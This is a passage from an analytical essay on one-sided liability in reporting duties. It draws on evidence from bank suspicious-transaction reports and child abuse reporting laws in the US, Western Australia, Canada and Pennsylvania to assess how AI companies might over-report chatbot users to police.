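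As fines rise from zero, successful prosecutions therefore rise and later fall back to their original level. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because the bank is spending money on checks and reports that convey no information. Takáts also concluded that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes, because the government investigates those crimes harder anyway, so a bank that stays silent is already more likely to be caught.

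The assumption that a report is a bare yes or no is probably the weakest one when applied to AI. An AI company can send the conversation itself, a risk score and a reviewer's comments. A thousand doubtful reports do little damage if the police can quickly tell them from urgent ones, but they make the urgent ones hard to find if an officer has to read each conversation. The evidence from banks is mixed. American reports rose steeply while prosecutions fell after 1999, as Takáts noted, but Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that inspections of Italian banks did not increase only low-quality reports.

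In the threshold formula, crying wolf means that a false alarm does more harm to society as the number of reports grows. An agency that receives ten reports a week can easily read one more. At ten thousand a week, each new report makes staff slightly less likely to reach the others, and no single company bears the harm from that delay.

### What pushes the other way

Competition is the most obvious restraint on false alarms, because a chatbot that refuses too many harmless questions loses customers to one that answers them, which raises the company's own C_FA. Wu doubts that competition was enough to protect speech on websites, because users often have few real alternatives, know little about what a site blocks and find switching a nuisance.

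Competition should limit refusals more than reports, because people notice a refusal at once but may never find out about a review or a report. None of the six companies that Cheon and colleagues studied disclosed whether it would notify users after a referral to the police. A missed case can become very public, as happened to OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. If police question a harmless user, that is unlikely to attract the same kind of attention.

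Companies also can't easily avoid the cost of human review, since they pay the reviewer whether or not a flag turns out to be right. If reviewing a conversation costs 2 units in the earlier example, the company's cheapest threshold for flagging rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%, roughly halfway back to society's. The Ash audit gives an idea of how much reviewing a stricter rule could save. For a September sample of 10,000 conversations, Stamatis and colleagues sent a conversation for review if the screening model had flagged it at least once in four runs and the chatbot's own safety classifier had not. Clinicians read 276 conversations, of which 45 (16%) involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For a December sample of the same size, the researchers required three flags out of four. Clinicians read 68 conversations, of which 35 (51%) involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The two samples came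 from different months, so the stricter rule may not explain the whole difference.

A company can avoid the cost of reviewing its flags by forwarding them straight to the authorities. Banks have found that hard to do because a compliance officer needs between half an hour and three hours to complete each report, according to an official estimate that Takáts cites. Software could fill in an AI company's report in seconds, so preparation time may hardly limit how many reports the company files unless the law requires a person to check each one.

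### The advantage of not looking

Duties that depend on actual knowledge, such as the American duty to report child sexual abuse material, give companies an incentive to know less. A provider that never scans its users' files avoids paying for software and reviewers, and it avoids the risk of a large fine for mishandling what a scan finds.

The comparison with banks fails when a company has to report only what it knows about. In Takáts's model, the government fines a bank for unreported laundering even if the bank never looked for it, so a large enough fine makes the bank look. If the duty depends on knowledge, a company that never looked isn't fined, so raising the fine makes looking riskier but still doesn't penalize companies for not looking. Companies that keep searching have more reason to report every doubtful file, while others may decide to stop searching.

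American lawmakers have dealt with a related problem, the risk that a website would be worse off for trying to filter content. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Wu explains that one of its purposes was to encourage websites to filter content by removing legal disincentives.

Deliberate ignorance doesn't always protect a company. A jury may consider what the company should have known, even if it didn't know it, and crisis protocols for chatbots require companies to detect suicidal users. Many companies also search for abuse material without a duty to do so, out of conscience or concern for their reputation. The incentive not to look is probably strongest for small, little-known companies and for new kinds of harm that nobody yet expects a company to detect. It may also affect product design, such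 as whether companies keep conversations at all.

### Four predictions

If one-sided liability works as these theories suggest, four things should happen after a government introduces a reporting duty or raises the penalty for failing to report.

1. The volume of reports rises faster than the harm itself. A rise alone is weak evidence of over-reporting, since companies that had been ignoring real cases would also send more reports if the law made them stop.

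2. Precision falls, because the additional reports concern less suspicious cases. In the worked example, each extra report has between a 0.5% and a 4.8% chance of being right. A fall in precision would show that companies had lowered their thresholds, though the thresholds could have been too high before. If precision held steady while volume grew, better detection would be a likelier explanation than fear.

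3. Receivers lose true cases in the volume. An agency whose staff doesn't grow with its workload should take longer to reach urgent reports, and may act on fewer real cases than before. This would be the clearest sign that reporting had gone too far. If the number of real cases it acts on keeps rising, the extra reports are doing some good, and the question is whether that good justifies the harm to people wrongly reported.

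4. Duties that depend on knowledge reduce searching. Companies should scan less, or store less that they could scan, than they would under a duty to search or under no duty at all. Less searching means fewer reports, so it could hide a rise in defensive reporting by the companies that still search. A researcher who counted only the total might conclude that the law had changed nothing.

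## Did mandatory reporting of child abuse find more abuse or only more reports?

American states began requiring doctors to report suspected child abuse in the 1960s. Researchers have since studied such duties in several countries, and their results depend on the kind of duty. American laws that require every adult to report do not seem to uncover more physical abuse. A narrower law in Western Australia, which required certain professionals to report sexual abuse, roughly doubled the number of cases the authorities confirmed.

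### How the duty spread

In 1962 the paediatrician Henry Kempe and his colleagues described the "battered-child syndrome" and argued that the hardest part of helping such children was identifying them. By 1967 every state had a law requiring some professionals to report. In 1974 Congress made these laws a condition of federal funding for child protection.

The early laws mostly required doctors to report physical injuries. States later added teachers, police officers and many other occupations, and extended the duty to neglect, sexual abuse and emotional harm. ASPE's *National Study of Child Protective Services Systems and Reform Efforts*, a review by the planning office of the US health department, found that some states required reports from clergy and veterinarians. In about a third of states, the duty also covered family and community members. Some states have since widened their laws,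 as Pennsylvania did after the Penn State abuse scandal.

Liability under these laws is one-sided. Children's Rights, an advocacy group, points out that people with a duty to report can face civil and criminal penalties for failing to report, but have immunity for mistaken reports made in good faith.

However, reporting can damage a teacher's or doctor's relationship with a family. A doctor who reports a family may never see the child again, and Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024) notes that fear of damaging the relationship deters some professionals from reporting.

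### From a phone call to a finding

American child protection agencies call each allegation they receive a referral. They screen out those that don't concern abuse or neglect, contain too little information or belong with another agency. The rest become reports, which the agency either investigates or, in some states, handles through an "alternative response" that offers the family help without deciding whether abuse took place.

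In the year to September 2024, agencies received about 4.37 million referrals, screened in 47.1% of them and found 532,228 children to be victims, according to *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), the blog Child Welfare Monitor's analysis of the latest federal report. The Child Welfare League of America's *The Nation's Children* (2026) gives a lower total of 4,087,496, apparently because it leaves out the federal estimate for states that don't count the referrals they reject.

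The share of allegations that agencies confirm depends on which children are counted. Of all the children who received an investigation or alternative response, 15.8% were victims. But that total includes children in alternative response, who can't receive a finding, and siblings who weren't the subject of any allegation. Among children with a finding either way, agencies substantiated abuse or neglect for about 22%. Among all children named in a referral, including those the agency screened out, the share is only about 7%, judging by the totals for the previous year in the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025).

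Professionals made 70.9% of the screened-in reports in 2023. Police and other legal staff accounted for 21.4%, schools for 21.1% and medical staff for 11.2%. Nonprofessionals, mostly parents, other relatives, friends and neighbours, made 14.8%. The rest of the reports came from anonymous or unclassified sources.

Agencies substantiate reports from some of these groups more often than from others. *Does a child maltreatment report source predict differences* (2024) followed 2.1 million children in 32 states for three years after their first report. Agencies substantiated reports from police, medical and social service staff at much higher rates than those from other professionals. Reports from professionals had higher odds of substantiation than those from nonprofessionals, and the children they reported were more likely to enter foster care straight away. But children reported by nonprofessionals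 were just as likely to enter foster care later, and slightly more likely to be reported again. This may be because neighbours can notice a real problem before there is enough evidence to prove it, whereas police officers often already have evidence when they make a report.

Agencies also screen in a smaller share of referrals than they used to, about 48% in 2024 compared with 57.6% in 2017. Georgia received about 124,500 referrals in both 2019 and 2023, but the share it screened in fell from 68% to 41%. If agencies were mainly screening out the weakest referrals, they should have substantiated a larger share of the rest. Nationally, that share fell slightly, from 16.8% of children in 2018 to 15.8% in 2024. Either screeners aren't very good at telling weak referrals from strong ones, or agencies became stricter about substantiation over the same years.

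### More reports but fewer confirmed cases

Using the longest American series, Finkelhor, Saito and Jones (2026) found in *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024* that the rate of substantiated sexual abuse had fallen by 70% since 1993, physical abuse by 63% and neglect by 31%. Overall reports to agencies increased, so the share that agencies confirm must have dropped substantially. This appears at first to support the prediction that reporting duties reduce precision.

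But precision also falls when the base rate of abuse falls, even if nobody lowers their threshold for reporting. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 children suffer abuse, and that people report half of those children and 1% of the others. Agencies receive 500 true reports and 990 false ones, so precision is 34%. If abuse then halves and the reporting rates stay the same, agencies receive 250 true reports and 995 false ones, and precision drops to 20%.

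Finkelhor and colleagues find the decline encouraging. They list possible causes, such as better medical coverage, more police and child protection staff, tougher prosecution and greater public awareness, but acknowledge that researchers have reached no consensus. Records from medical examiners, which don't depend on anyone's decision to substantiate a report, also show fewer killings of children under six. Child Welfare Monitor is more sceptical, at least about recent years, because states have changed their definitions, screening and standards of proof.

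But a real decline in abuse can't explain why reports rose. In the example, the total falls from 1,490 to 1,245. If reports rose while abuse declined, people must have started reporting children they would not have reported before, or noticing more of the abuse that remained. Every state already had a reporting law in 1993, so researchers can't use the series to separate the effect of the duty from the effects of decades of training, publicity and changing ideas about how to treat children. To do that, they need to compare places with different laws, or the same place before and after its law changed.

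### Making everyone a reporter

Some states require every adult to report suspected abuse. *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) compared states with and without this duty, using national data on 204,414 children reported for physical abuse in 2013. The two groups of states had similar rates of total reports and of confirmed reports. But once the researchers adjusted for differences between the children, each report was less likely to be confirmed in states with the universal duty. The gap was almost twice as large for reports from nonprofessionals as for those from professionals.

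This result doesn't fit a simple theory of defensive reporting, which predicts more reports under the wider duty. Perhaps many neighbours and relatives don't know that the law applies to them, or don't expect anyone to prosecute them for not reporting. An AI company with a legal department would know which reporting laws apply to it. The study covers only one year, and states with universal duties may define abuse or weigh evidence differently from the others, so the lower chance of confirmation may have little to do with who must report.

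A second comparison, in *State Child Welfare Policies and the Measurement of Child Maltreatment* (Day, Tach and Mihalec-Adkins, 2021), comes closer to the predicted pattern. States that expanded the duty to report, centralised the intake of calls and added staff saw 32% more reports but 5% to 6% fewer substantiated ones, according to the summary in *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine State Child Maltreatment Policies* (Luo, Epstein and colleagues, 2026). It is hard to know how much of the increase came from the expanded duty, because a single well-staffed hotline makes reporting easier regardless of what the law requires.

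Child Trends used 2019 data to study universal reporting duties, compulsory training for reporters and permission to report anonymously. It found no relationship between these policies and the overall chance of a report being substantiated. In states with each policy, agencies were less likely to substantiate reports of neglect alone than reports involving other kinds of abuse. Child Trends concluded that the policies don't help people detect neglect accurately. But its brief doesn't give the equivalent gap for states without the policies, so neglect may be hard to identify with or without them, because people easily confuse it with poverty.

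Luo and colleagues' results appear to favour strict reporting duties. They used language models to score 411 items of state policy from 2021 and sorted the states into four groups. The six states with the weakest reporting requirements had about 17.5 substantiated cases per 1,000 children, compared with 9.7 in a group of twelve states with strict requirements, broad definitions of abuse and wide use of alternative response. Repeated abuse was also more common in the six states, but deaths did not differ significantly.

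The differences in recorded victims may reflect how states classify cases rather than strict duties preventing abuse. Children in alternative response don't count as victims, so states that use it widely will record fewer of them. When the researchers counted every screened-in report instead, the six states still ranked highest, but only one of the differences between groups remained statistically significant. One year of data, with six states in the crucial group, can't establish the direction of causation.

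### A new duty in Western Australia

Western Australia offers better evidence because the data cover the years before and after a reporting duty began. From 1 January 2009, doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police officers there had to report suspected child sexual abuse. Mathews, Lee and Norman (2016), in *Impact of a new mandatory reporting law on reporting and identification*, compared reports from these professions in the three years before the law and the four years after it. The first three rows below give the yearly averages, and the percentages are calculated from them.

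| | Before the law | After the law | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 662 | 2,448 | 1,786 |
| Investigations | 451 | 1,363 | 912 |
| Substantiated cases | 160 | 327 | 167 |
| Substantiated share of investigations | 35% | 24% | 18% of the extra investigations |
| Substantiated share of reports | 24% | 13% | 9% of the extra reports |

Reports nearly quadrupled and the share that led to a confirmed case fell by almost half, as the theory of one-sided liability predicts. But the authorities also confirmed twice as many cases of sexual abuse, which would not have happened if the additional reports had been purely defensive.

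The right-hand column is the most useful for judging the law. If the numbers would have stayed the same without the law, it produced about ten unconfirmed reports for each additional confirmed case. The agency screened out about half of the extra reports without investigating them. The extra investigations included between four and five unconfirmed ones for each additional confirmed case. Under the threshold rule from the previous section, these investigations were worthwhile on average if missing a sexually abused child does at least five times as much harm as investigating a family needlessly. Many people would accept that ratio, though they might not accept it for a vaguer or less serious harm.

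Even if the additional reports were worthwhile on average, many may have been wasted. The clearest may have been right half the time and the most doubtful almost never, in which case a slightly higher threshold for reporting would have kept most of the gain.

The study had no comparison state, so other events might account for some of the rise. For example, publicity about abuse increased reports in Victoria during these years, although Victoria's duty was more than a decade old. Still, reports in Western Australia jumped directly after the law and, according to the researchers, stabilised after the third year. They wrote this on the website of Mandate Now, a British group that campaigns for mandatory reporting. Even at the new peak, there was one report for every 210 children.

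They also argue that sexual abuse differs from other maltreatment in this respect. Where reports in Australian states have risen rapidly for years, neglect and domestic violence have driven the increase, and changes to law and policy have brought the numbers down just as quickly, as when New South Wales raised its legal threshold for reporting. This matters when reading American statistics, because neglect accounts for 65.4% of victims in the United States and sexual abuse for only 7.7%, according to CWLA. A duty limited to sexual abuse could work well even in a country where most reports are unconfirmed allegations of neglect.

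### What Canadian adults remember

The studies described so far all rely on agencies' own findings. Tonmyr, Mathews and colleagues (2018), in *Does mandatory reporting legislation increase contact with child protection?*, instead used a 2012 survey that asked 18,561 Canadian-born adults about physical abuse, sexual abuse and violence between parents or other partners at home during their childhoods. The survey also asked whether, before turning 16, they had ever talked to anyone from a child protection organisation about difficulties at home.

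Canadian provinces introduced reporting duties between 1965 and 1981. Among people who said they had suffered maltreatment, 4.1% of those born by 1965 had been in contact with child protection, compared with 15.3% of those born after their province's law. Contact rose by more percentage points among people who described all three kinds of maltreatment (from 16.6% to 47.8%) than among those who described only one (from 2.3% to 7.9%).

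The survey also gives a rough idea of false alarms, which agency records cannot. Among adults who reported no maltreatment, contact with child protection rose from 1.1% to 2.9% between the two generations. About 32% of Canadian adults say they experienced some maltreatment. If that share applied to both generations, then out of every 1,000 people, the number who reported maltreatment and had contact would have risen from about 13 to 49, and the number who had contact but reported no maltreatment from about 7 to 20. Precision, the share of contacts that involved people who reported maltreatment, would have risen from roughly 64% to 71%, even though contact with people who reported none nearly tripled.

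These percentages are rough. The survey's definition of physical abuse includes slaps on the face and spanking with a hard object, and a narrower definition would lower the measured precision. The survey didn't cover neglect, so some of the apparent false alarms may have involved neglected children. Older people may have forgotten a social worker's visit. Part of the increase came before the laws. Among maltreated people born after 1965 but no later than the year their province introduced mandatory reporting, 8.6% had been in contact with child protection services, about twice the earlier figure, though the estimate is imprecise. Those services were growing anyway, so the laws probably caused only part of the increase.

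The paper doesn't claim that the laws made children's lives better, and calls that an important, unanswered question. Even after the laws, most people who remembered maltreatment had never spoken to a child protection worker, so many cases can be missed even while some families are over-reported.

### Skill and willingness to report

People working under the same state law report at very different rates. *Institutional Variation in Child Maltreatment Reporting* (Baron, Baum and colleagues, 2026) linked data on Michigan's public schools to child protection reports from 2017 to 2024. At some schools hardly any pupils had been reported by the end of primary school, while at others more than half had.

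The researchers used a statistical model to separate two reasons why one school might report more than another. Its staff may be better at recognising children in danger (a better classifier), or they may be willing to report on weaker suspicion (a lower threshold). Skill explained more than twice as much of the variation as willingness did, and the schools that reported more tended to be better at identifying high-risk cases.

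If that is right, a high volume of reports is poor evidence of fear. In the model's simulations, proposals to reduce reporting rates or make them more equal generally did more harm than good, because more high-risk cases went unreported. Training staff to recognise danger brought large benefits. Whether a proposal does more harm than good depends on how much harm the model assigns to a needless investigation, and people who have been through one may rate that harm higher than economists do. The study also doesn't show what would happen if Michigan removed the duty to report, because all the schools it compares have that duty.

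### Is an unsubstantiated report a false alarm?

Douglas Besharov, a lawyer and the first director of the federal centre on child abuse, argued in the 1980s that Americans were reporting too much. Well over half of reports were proving unfounded. He blamed vague laws and fear of liability, and warned that weak reports were distracting caseworkers from children in serious danger. David Finkelhor, a sociologist, replied in 1990 that confirmed cases had risen along with reports, and that professionals still knew of many abused children whom no agency had ever been aware of. He also objected to treating every unfounded report as a mistake.

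Critics today focus more on the harm to families. Louras (2024), in *The Runaway Train of Mandated Reporting*, argues that the duty has not been shown to help the 240,000 children it is meant to protect, and that it harms ten times as many others, disproportionately from marginalised communities. Louras would end the duty but leave professionals free to report and train them to do it well. Children's Rights says that neglect laws in most states are broad enough to cover poor housing or a lack of child care. Some professionals report families to get them help, but the report leads to an investigation instead. Mical Raz, a physician and historian, told LAist that there is now "a wealth of evidence" that more reporting is not associated with better outcomes for children.

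Defenders reply that a needless investigation is easier to see than a child whom nobody reported. Child Welfare Monitor objects to the recent effort in several states to discourage calls about poverty, and says that changes in what reporters are told may explain some of the latest dip in referrals. Texas and Arkansas stopped accepting anonymous reports shortly before the 2024 reporting year, and referrals then fell by about 6% in Texas and 10% in Arkansas. Supporters of such bans consider anonymous calls frivolous and traumatic for families, while Child Welfare Monitor cites research finding that these calls save children's lives. The fall in referrals fits either view, because nobody knows what the missing callers would have reported.

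Much of this dispute is about what happened to the children in unsubstantiated cases. Brett Drake pointed out in a 1996 article that an agency can substantiate a report only if the harm is serious enough to meet the legal definition and there is enough evidence of it. A caseworker may believe that a father hit his daughter but be unable to prove it because she is too young to talk. Another may establish what happened and decide that it was bad parenting but not abuse. Agencies record both cases as unsubstantiated, along with malicious calls and honest mistakes.

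Later researchers tested whether substantiation made much difference. Jon Hussey and colleagues (2005) compared the behaviour and development of children with substantiated and unsubstantiated reports, and their title asked whether substantiation was a "distinction without a difference". Patricia Kohl, Melissa Jonson-Reid and Drake (2009) used a national sample in their paper, *Time to Leave Substantiation Behind*. According to Child Welfare Monitor's summary of this research, a report by itself predicts later reports and developmental problems almost as well as a substantiated report does.

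This weakens the claim that most unsubstantiated reports are baseless, but it doesn't prove that the children were abused. Families that come to an agency's attention often have other problems, such as poverty, addiction or violence in the neighbourhood, which can affect a child's development even if no parent is abusive. Agencies may also give more help to children in substantiated cases, which would narrow the difference between the two groups. Defenders of mandatory reporting can reasonably say that reporters are finding children who need help, though critics can reasonably answer that needing help doesn't justify investigating a family for abuse.

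Substantiation rates also change when officials change the standard of evidence. In 2022, New York State raised its standard from "some credible evidence" of abuse to "a fair preponderance of the evidence", which requires investigators to find abuse more likely than not. A report that would have been substantiated before the change could now be unsubstantiated. In New York City, agencies substantiated 22.6% of reports in the 2024 fiscal year, down from between 35% and 40% in the decade before the pandemic, according to the Center for New York City Affairs' *Watching the Numbers 2025* (2025). The decline began during the pandemic, before the new standard took effect, so other changes must have contributed.

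Comparing states is even riskier. Maine finds 15.4 victims per 1,000 children and New Jersey finds 1.2, but Child Welfare Monitor notes that abuse and neglect are unlikely to be more than ten times as common in Maine.

The link between a substantiation rate and precision can be written out. Let *s* be the share of investigated reports that the agency substantiates, *t* the share of those that are truly abuse or neglect, and *u* the share of unsubstantiated reports that are truly abuse or neglect as well. Then

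precision = *st* + (1 − *s*)*u*

If every substantiated finding is correct, the American substantiation rate of about 22% implies a precision of about 30% when one in ten unsubstantiated reports also involved real maltreatment, and about 61% when half did. The official figures are compatible with either because they don't measure *u*. Subtracting the substantiation rate from 100% and calling the remainder false alarms assumes that *u* is zero.

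The same problem would arise with misuse reports from AI companies. If police made an arrest after 5% of them, the other 95% would include reports about thriller writers, people venting, and some dangerous users the police couldn't build a case against.

Substantiation rates are more informative when an agency applies the same standard to the same kind of harm and only the reporting changes. The Western Australian comparison comes close to this. If *t* and *u* stay roughly constant, a falling rate means reporters are sending in weaker cases, even though nobody knows the true precision. Analysts can also compare police, teachers and neighbours within one agency if they allow for the extra evidence that police bring. Substantiation rates can't show how many abused children went unreported, because the rates count only reported cases. Surveys such as the Canadian one can fill part of that gap,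 but only once the children have grown up.

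## What happens to an agency that gets more reports than it can handle?

When Western Australia's new reporting duty nearly quadrupled reports of sexual abuse, the authorities coped partly by not investigating about half of the extra ones. In Pennsylvania, about 42,000 calls to the child abuse hotline went unanswered in 2015, the first year after the state widened its reporting laws.

### Pennsylvania after the Sandusky case

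In November 2011, prosecutors charged Jerry Sandusky, a former football coach at Pennsylvania State University, with sexually abusing boys. That year the state legislature created a task force to review the state's child protection laws. By the end of 2014 the state had enacted 23 laws in response, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Human Services' *Annual Child Abuse Report 2014*. From 31 December 2014, more people had to report suspected abuse, and the penalties for failing to report it were higher.

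Reports rose by 39% in a year. The figures up to 2015 come from the Pennsylvania Department of Human Services' *Annual Child Protective Services Report 2015*, and those for 2024 from WRAW's *Child Abuse Reports Rise in Lancaster, Fall in Berks* (2025).

| Year | Reports of suspected abuse | Substantiated | Share substantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 23,181 | 4,152 | 17.9% |
| 2011 | 24,378 | 3,408 | 14.0% |
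| 2014 | 29,273 | 3,340 | 11.4% |
| 2015 | 40,590 | 4,203 | 10.4% |
| 2024 | 41,070 | 4,756 | 11.6% |

Between 2014 and 2015, reports in Pennsylvania rose by 11,317 and substantiated cases by 863, or about twelve additional unconfirmed reports for each additional confirmed one. That ratio is slightly worse than Western Australia's. Most of the extra reports also seem to have been less serious. Pennsylvania passes a report to the police if it alleges certain crimes or an abuser from outside the family, and the number it passed on rose by only 4%, from 9,966 to 10,355.

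The new duty can't explain the whole fall in the substantiation rate, because most of it happened earlier. Between 2011 and 2014, reports rose by 20% while confirmed cases fell slightly. Publicity about Sandusky may have made people more willing to call before the law required more of them to.

The gain in confirmed cases is also hard to interpret, because the state redefined abuse at the same time. Physical abuse used to require severe pain or lasting impairment, and now requires only substantial pain or some impairment. Caseworkers used to have to show a pattern of failing to supervise a child to establish neglect, but now a single serious failure can count. The state also added school employees, parents' former partners and others to the list of people who can count as perpetrators.

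The definition of sexual abuse hardly changed, which makes it a better basis for comparison. Confirmed reports involving sexual abuse rose by 13%, from 1,740 to 1,960, while all other confirmed reports rose by 40%, from 1,600 to 2,243. Much of the apparent gain may therefore be cases that caseworkers would have had to reject a year earlier.

Several other changes added to the hotline's work in 2015. Teachers now had to contact the hotline, called ChildLine, themselves instead of leaving the report to a superior. ChildLine's new computer system took in reports of less serious concerns, which counties had previously kept themselves. The state trained 497,285 people to recognise and report abuse. It also required background checks for more employees and volunteers, which raised requests for checks through ChildLine from 587,545 to 1,536,921.

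Eugene DePasquale, Pennsylvania's auditor general, thought the unanswered calls were so urgent that he published his findings before finishing the audit. In *Auditor General DePasquale Says Children’s Lives Being Put at Risk*, he said the legislature had strengthened the law without paying for its enforcement. The 42,000 calls were about one in five of the total and included hang-ups and busy signals, according to WNEP's *Audit Reveals ChildLine Understaffed* (2016). Some callers must have tried again, so the hotline lost fewer than 42,000 reports, but nobody knows how many it lost or how serious those reports were.

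The state's other figures don't show whether children came to more harm either. Confirmed deaths and near-deaths from abuse rose from 88 in 2014 to 127 in 2016, according to Open Minds' *Pennsylvania Reports 50% Rise In Child Abuse Deaths & Near Fatalities* (2019), but the 2014 laws had also made it easier to classify a child's death as abuse. The surge in reports didn't lead to a surge in children being removed from their homes. Pennsylvania Partnerships for Children's *2017 The State of Child Welfare* (2017) counted 10,567 children entering foster care and 10,635 leaving it in a year when reports rose by over 38%. The new cases may have been mild, or caseworkers may not have had time to find the serious ones.

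### How overload works

Delays begin before an agency receives more reports than it can handle, because reports arrive unevenly. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, a team that can process *m* reports a day and receives *r* takes an average of 1/(*m* − *r*) days to finish each one, including the wait. A team that can process 100 a day takes a little over an hour per report on average if it receives 80 a day, and a full day if it receives 99. If it receives 110, the backlog grows by ten a day, and after 100 days each new report has ten days' work ahead of it.

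Staff can shorten the queue by screening faster, but they already work quickly. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. The teams had minutes to decide on each family, using the caller's account and any agency records. They sent an investigator to about 30% of families, and many of the others never learned that anyone had reported them.

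More reports can lead an agency to investigate fewer true cases, even if its screeners work as carefully as before. Suppose a child protection agency can carry out 300 investigations a month. It receives 1,000 reports a month, of which 100 are true. Its screeners pass on 90% of the true reports and 20% of the others, so they request 270 investigations, and the agency reaches 90 abused children. Then a new law doubles the reports to 2,000 but adds only ten true ones. With the same skill, the screeners request 477 investigations, of which 99 concern abused children. The agency can carry out only 300, and if it can't tell which of the 477 matter most, it reaches about 62 of those children. With enough investigators, it would have reached all 99.

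The agency could instead attempt all 477 investigations by spending less time on each, but investigators would then interview fewer people and confirm less of the actual abuse. In Pennsylvania, if a county didn't submit a finding within 60 days, regulations required the state to treat the report as unfounded, even if the abuse was real, though in 2016 the state was considering a waiver. An unfounded report stays on file for only about a year unless the family accepts services, so the next caseworker may not learn about it. A low substantiation rate at an overloaded agency is therefore even weaker evidence of bad reporting than usual.

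Agencies try to deal with urgent cases first, but they can't tell whether a call is urgent until someone answers it. When all the lines are busy, a nurse reporting an injured baby is no more likely to get through than a neighbour with a vague worry.

### Does a heavy workload cause missed abuse?

Overload probably does harm, but there is little direct evidence. The United States lacks basic comparable statistics on how many cases its caseworkers handle, according to *CW Workforce Retention* (2024). *CPS Case Intensity, Workload, and Outcomes* (Zhou, McClanahan and Zhang, 2026) linked eight years of records from one state and found that outcomes varied with how long caseworkers had been in the job. This suggests that overwork may do harm indirectly, by driving out experienced caseworkers. But the finding is a correlation, and it concerns experience rather than the number of cases.

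It is hard to judge an agency's failure by repeated maltreatment, because repeat reports are common even in ordinary conditions. *Lifetime rates and types of subsequent child protection system contact* found that in California, 64% of children who were first investigated for neglect alone and stayed with their families were reported again before they grew up. For those first investigated as infants, the figure was above 80%. With rates that high, the effect of a busy year would be hard to detect. *How Can Data Drive Policy and Practice in Child Welfare* reports that most cases in Ontario recur because the family has a chronic problem, which even a caseworker with enough time may be unable to solve.

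Pennsylvania's recent figures suggest that an agency can handle a high volume of reports if it has enough people. Investigations lasting more than 60 days rose from 254 in 2021 to 661 in 2023, and the Pennsylvania Department of Human Services blamed staff shortages in the counties. In 2024 the state began working with counties on recruitment and retention. Reports rose slightly that year, but overdue investigations fell to 310, and then to 72 in 2025. The state doesn't show that its recruitment work caused the improvement, and these figures don't measure how much abuse was missed.

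The best causal evidence is about how an agency uses a limited number of investigations. In the Colorado trial (sample of 4,681), Grimon and Mills randomly chose which reported families would have a risk score from 1 to 20. The score was a prediction, based on past records, of whether the child would enter foster care within two years. Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated the same share of both groups.

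The number of reports didn't vary in that experiment, so it can't show what happens when an agency gets too many. It does show that investigating the wrong families does serious harm, which overload could increase. Grimon and Mills also calculated that most Californian children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had been reported before without an investigation. Some of those earlier reports may have been rightly rejected because the abuse began later. Researchers could isolate the effect of volume by comparing similar reports that happened to arrive in busy and quiet weeks.

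### People who stop asking for help

An agency's records also can't show who stayed silent because of the duty to report. *Adding Friction to Mandatory Reporting*, by Fathallah, Myers and Rabelo, cites a 2016 survey by Lippy, Burk and Hobart in which 74% of people who had used a domestic violence hotline feared that someone would report them to the police. The paper also says that 29% of victims had not sought help from friends or family because they feared a report, and that similar fears had kept 27.5% from using services, including medical care. In a later study by Lippy and colleagues, 65.1% said that mandatory reporting had led nowhere or made things worse.

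The survey sampled hotline users, who had all sought help at least once, so it missed victims who were too frightened to contact anyone. But people with a bad experience of reporting may have been keener to take part. The survey had no comparison group in a place without a reporting duty, so it is unclear how many victims would have kept quiet anyway, out of shame or fear of their partner. The 65.1% figure also combines reports that did harm with reports that did nothing.

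Fathallah and colleagues also cite research that helps explain the fear. Mothers, particularly mothers of colour, may hide a partner's violence because they expect the authorities to take their children, and students avoid confiding in university staff who would have to report sexual misconduct. Only three US states, including Pennsylvania, let victims of domestic violence refuse a report by a health worker, usually under strict conditions. Fathallah and colleagues argue against mandatory reporting, and their evidence shows more clearly that some people are deterred than how many. In Western Australia, confirmed cases doubled after the reporting duty began, so any loss from deterrence there was probably smaller than the gain from extra reports.

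Deterring victims from confiding in doctors makes overload worse in one respect, because the agency loses true reports while mistaken ones keep coming.

### Reports made by software

Volume would be at least as big a problem if the reports came from AI companies. A single company could match Pennsylvania's surge by lowering one threshold, but the police could not recruit and train officers any faster. They already face a similar problem with platforms' reports of child sexual abuse material.

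Police who get a report from an AI company also lack context, as child protection agencies do. According to *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* (2022), these agencies know least about a child at the hotline stage, when they make some of their most important decisions. But a hotline worker can ask a teacher whether the child has bruises or seems afraid to go home, while a reviewer at an AI company can send the police more of the conversation but has never met the user. Past records may not help much either. In the Colorado trial, 70% of the children had a history with the agency, but many people who write something alarming to a chatbot will have no police record.

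Written reports have advantages over phone calls. They arrive even when every phone line is busy. If a company sends them in a standard format, software can also merge duplicates, match names to existing records and put apparent emergencies at the top before an officer reads anything.

Automatic sorting is less reliable than that suggests. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, notes that studies of such tools have reached different conclusions. The Colorado score worked well as advice. Social workers didn't follow it mechanically, and simulations by Grimon and Mills suggest that they did better than the score would have done alone. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania goes further, strongly encouraging hotline staff to investigate the highest-scoring cases, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Both tools rely on years of the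 agencies' own records, but a police force receiving its first chatbot reports would have no such history.

The police could use the company's own risk score to prioritize reports, but a company that reports defensively has an incentive to mark doubtful cases as urgent. The police would need to track how each company's earlier reports turned out before they could trust its scores. Even with good scores, an officer would still have to find the person and talk to them, which is the slowest part of the work.

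## Do banks report too much when only silence is punished?

Banks resemble AI companies more than teachers or doctors do, because a large bank uses software to screen millions of payments and decides how suspicious a payment must look before a person examines it. American banks report more every year and risk little by doing so. It is less clear that the fear of fines has made their reports worse, and the most careful study, from Italy, found no sign of such an effect.

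### From alert to report

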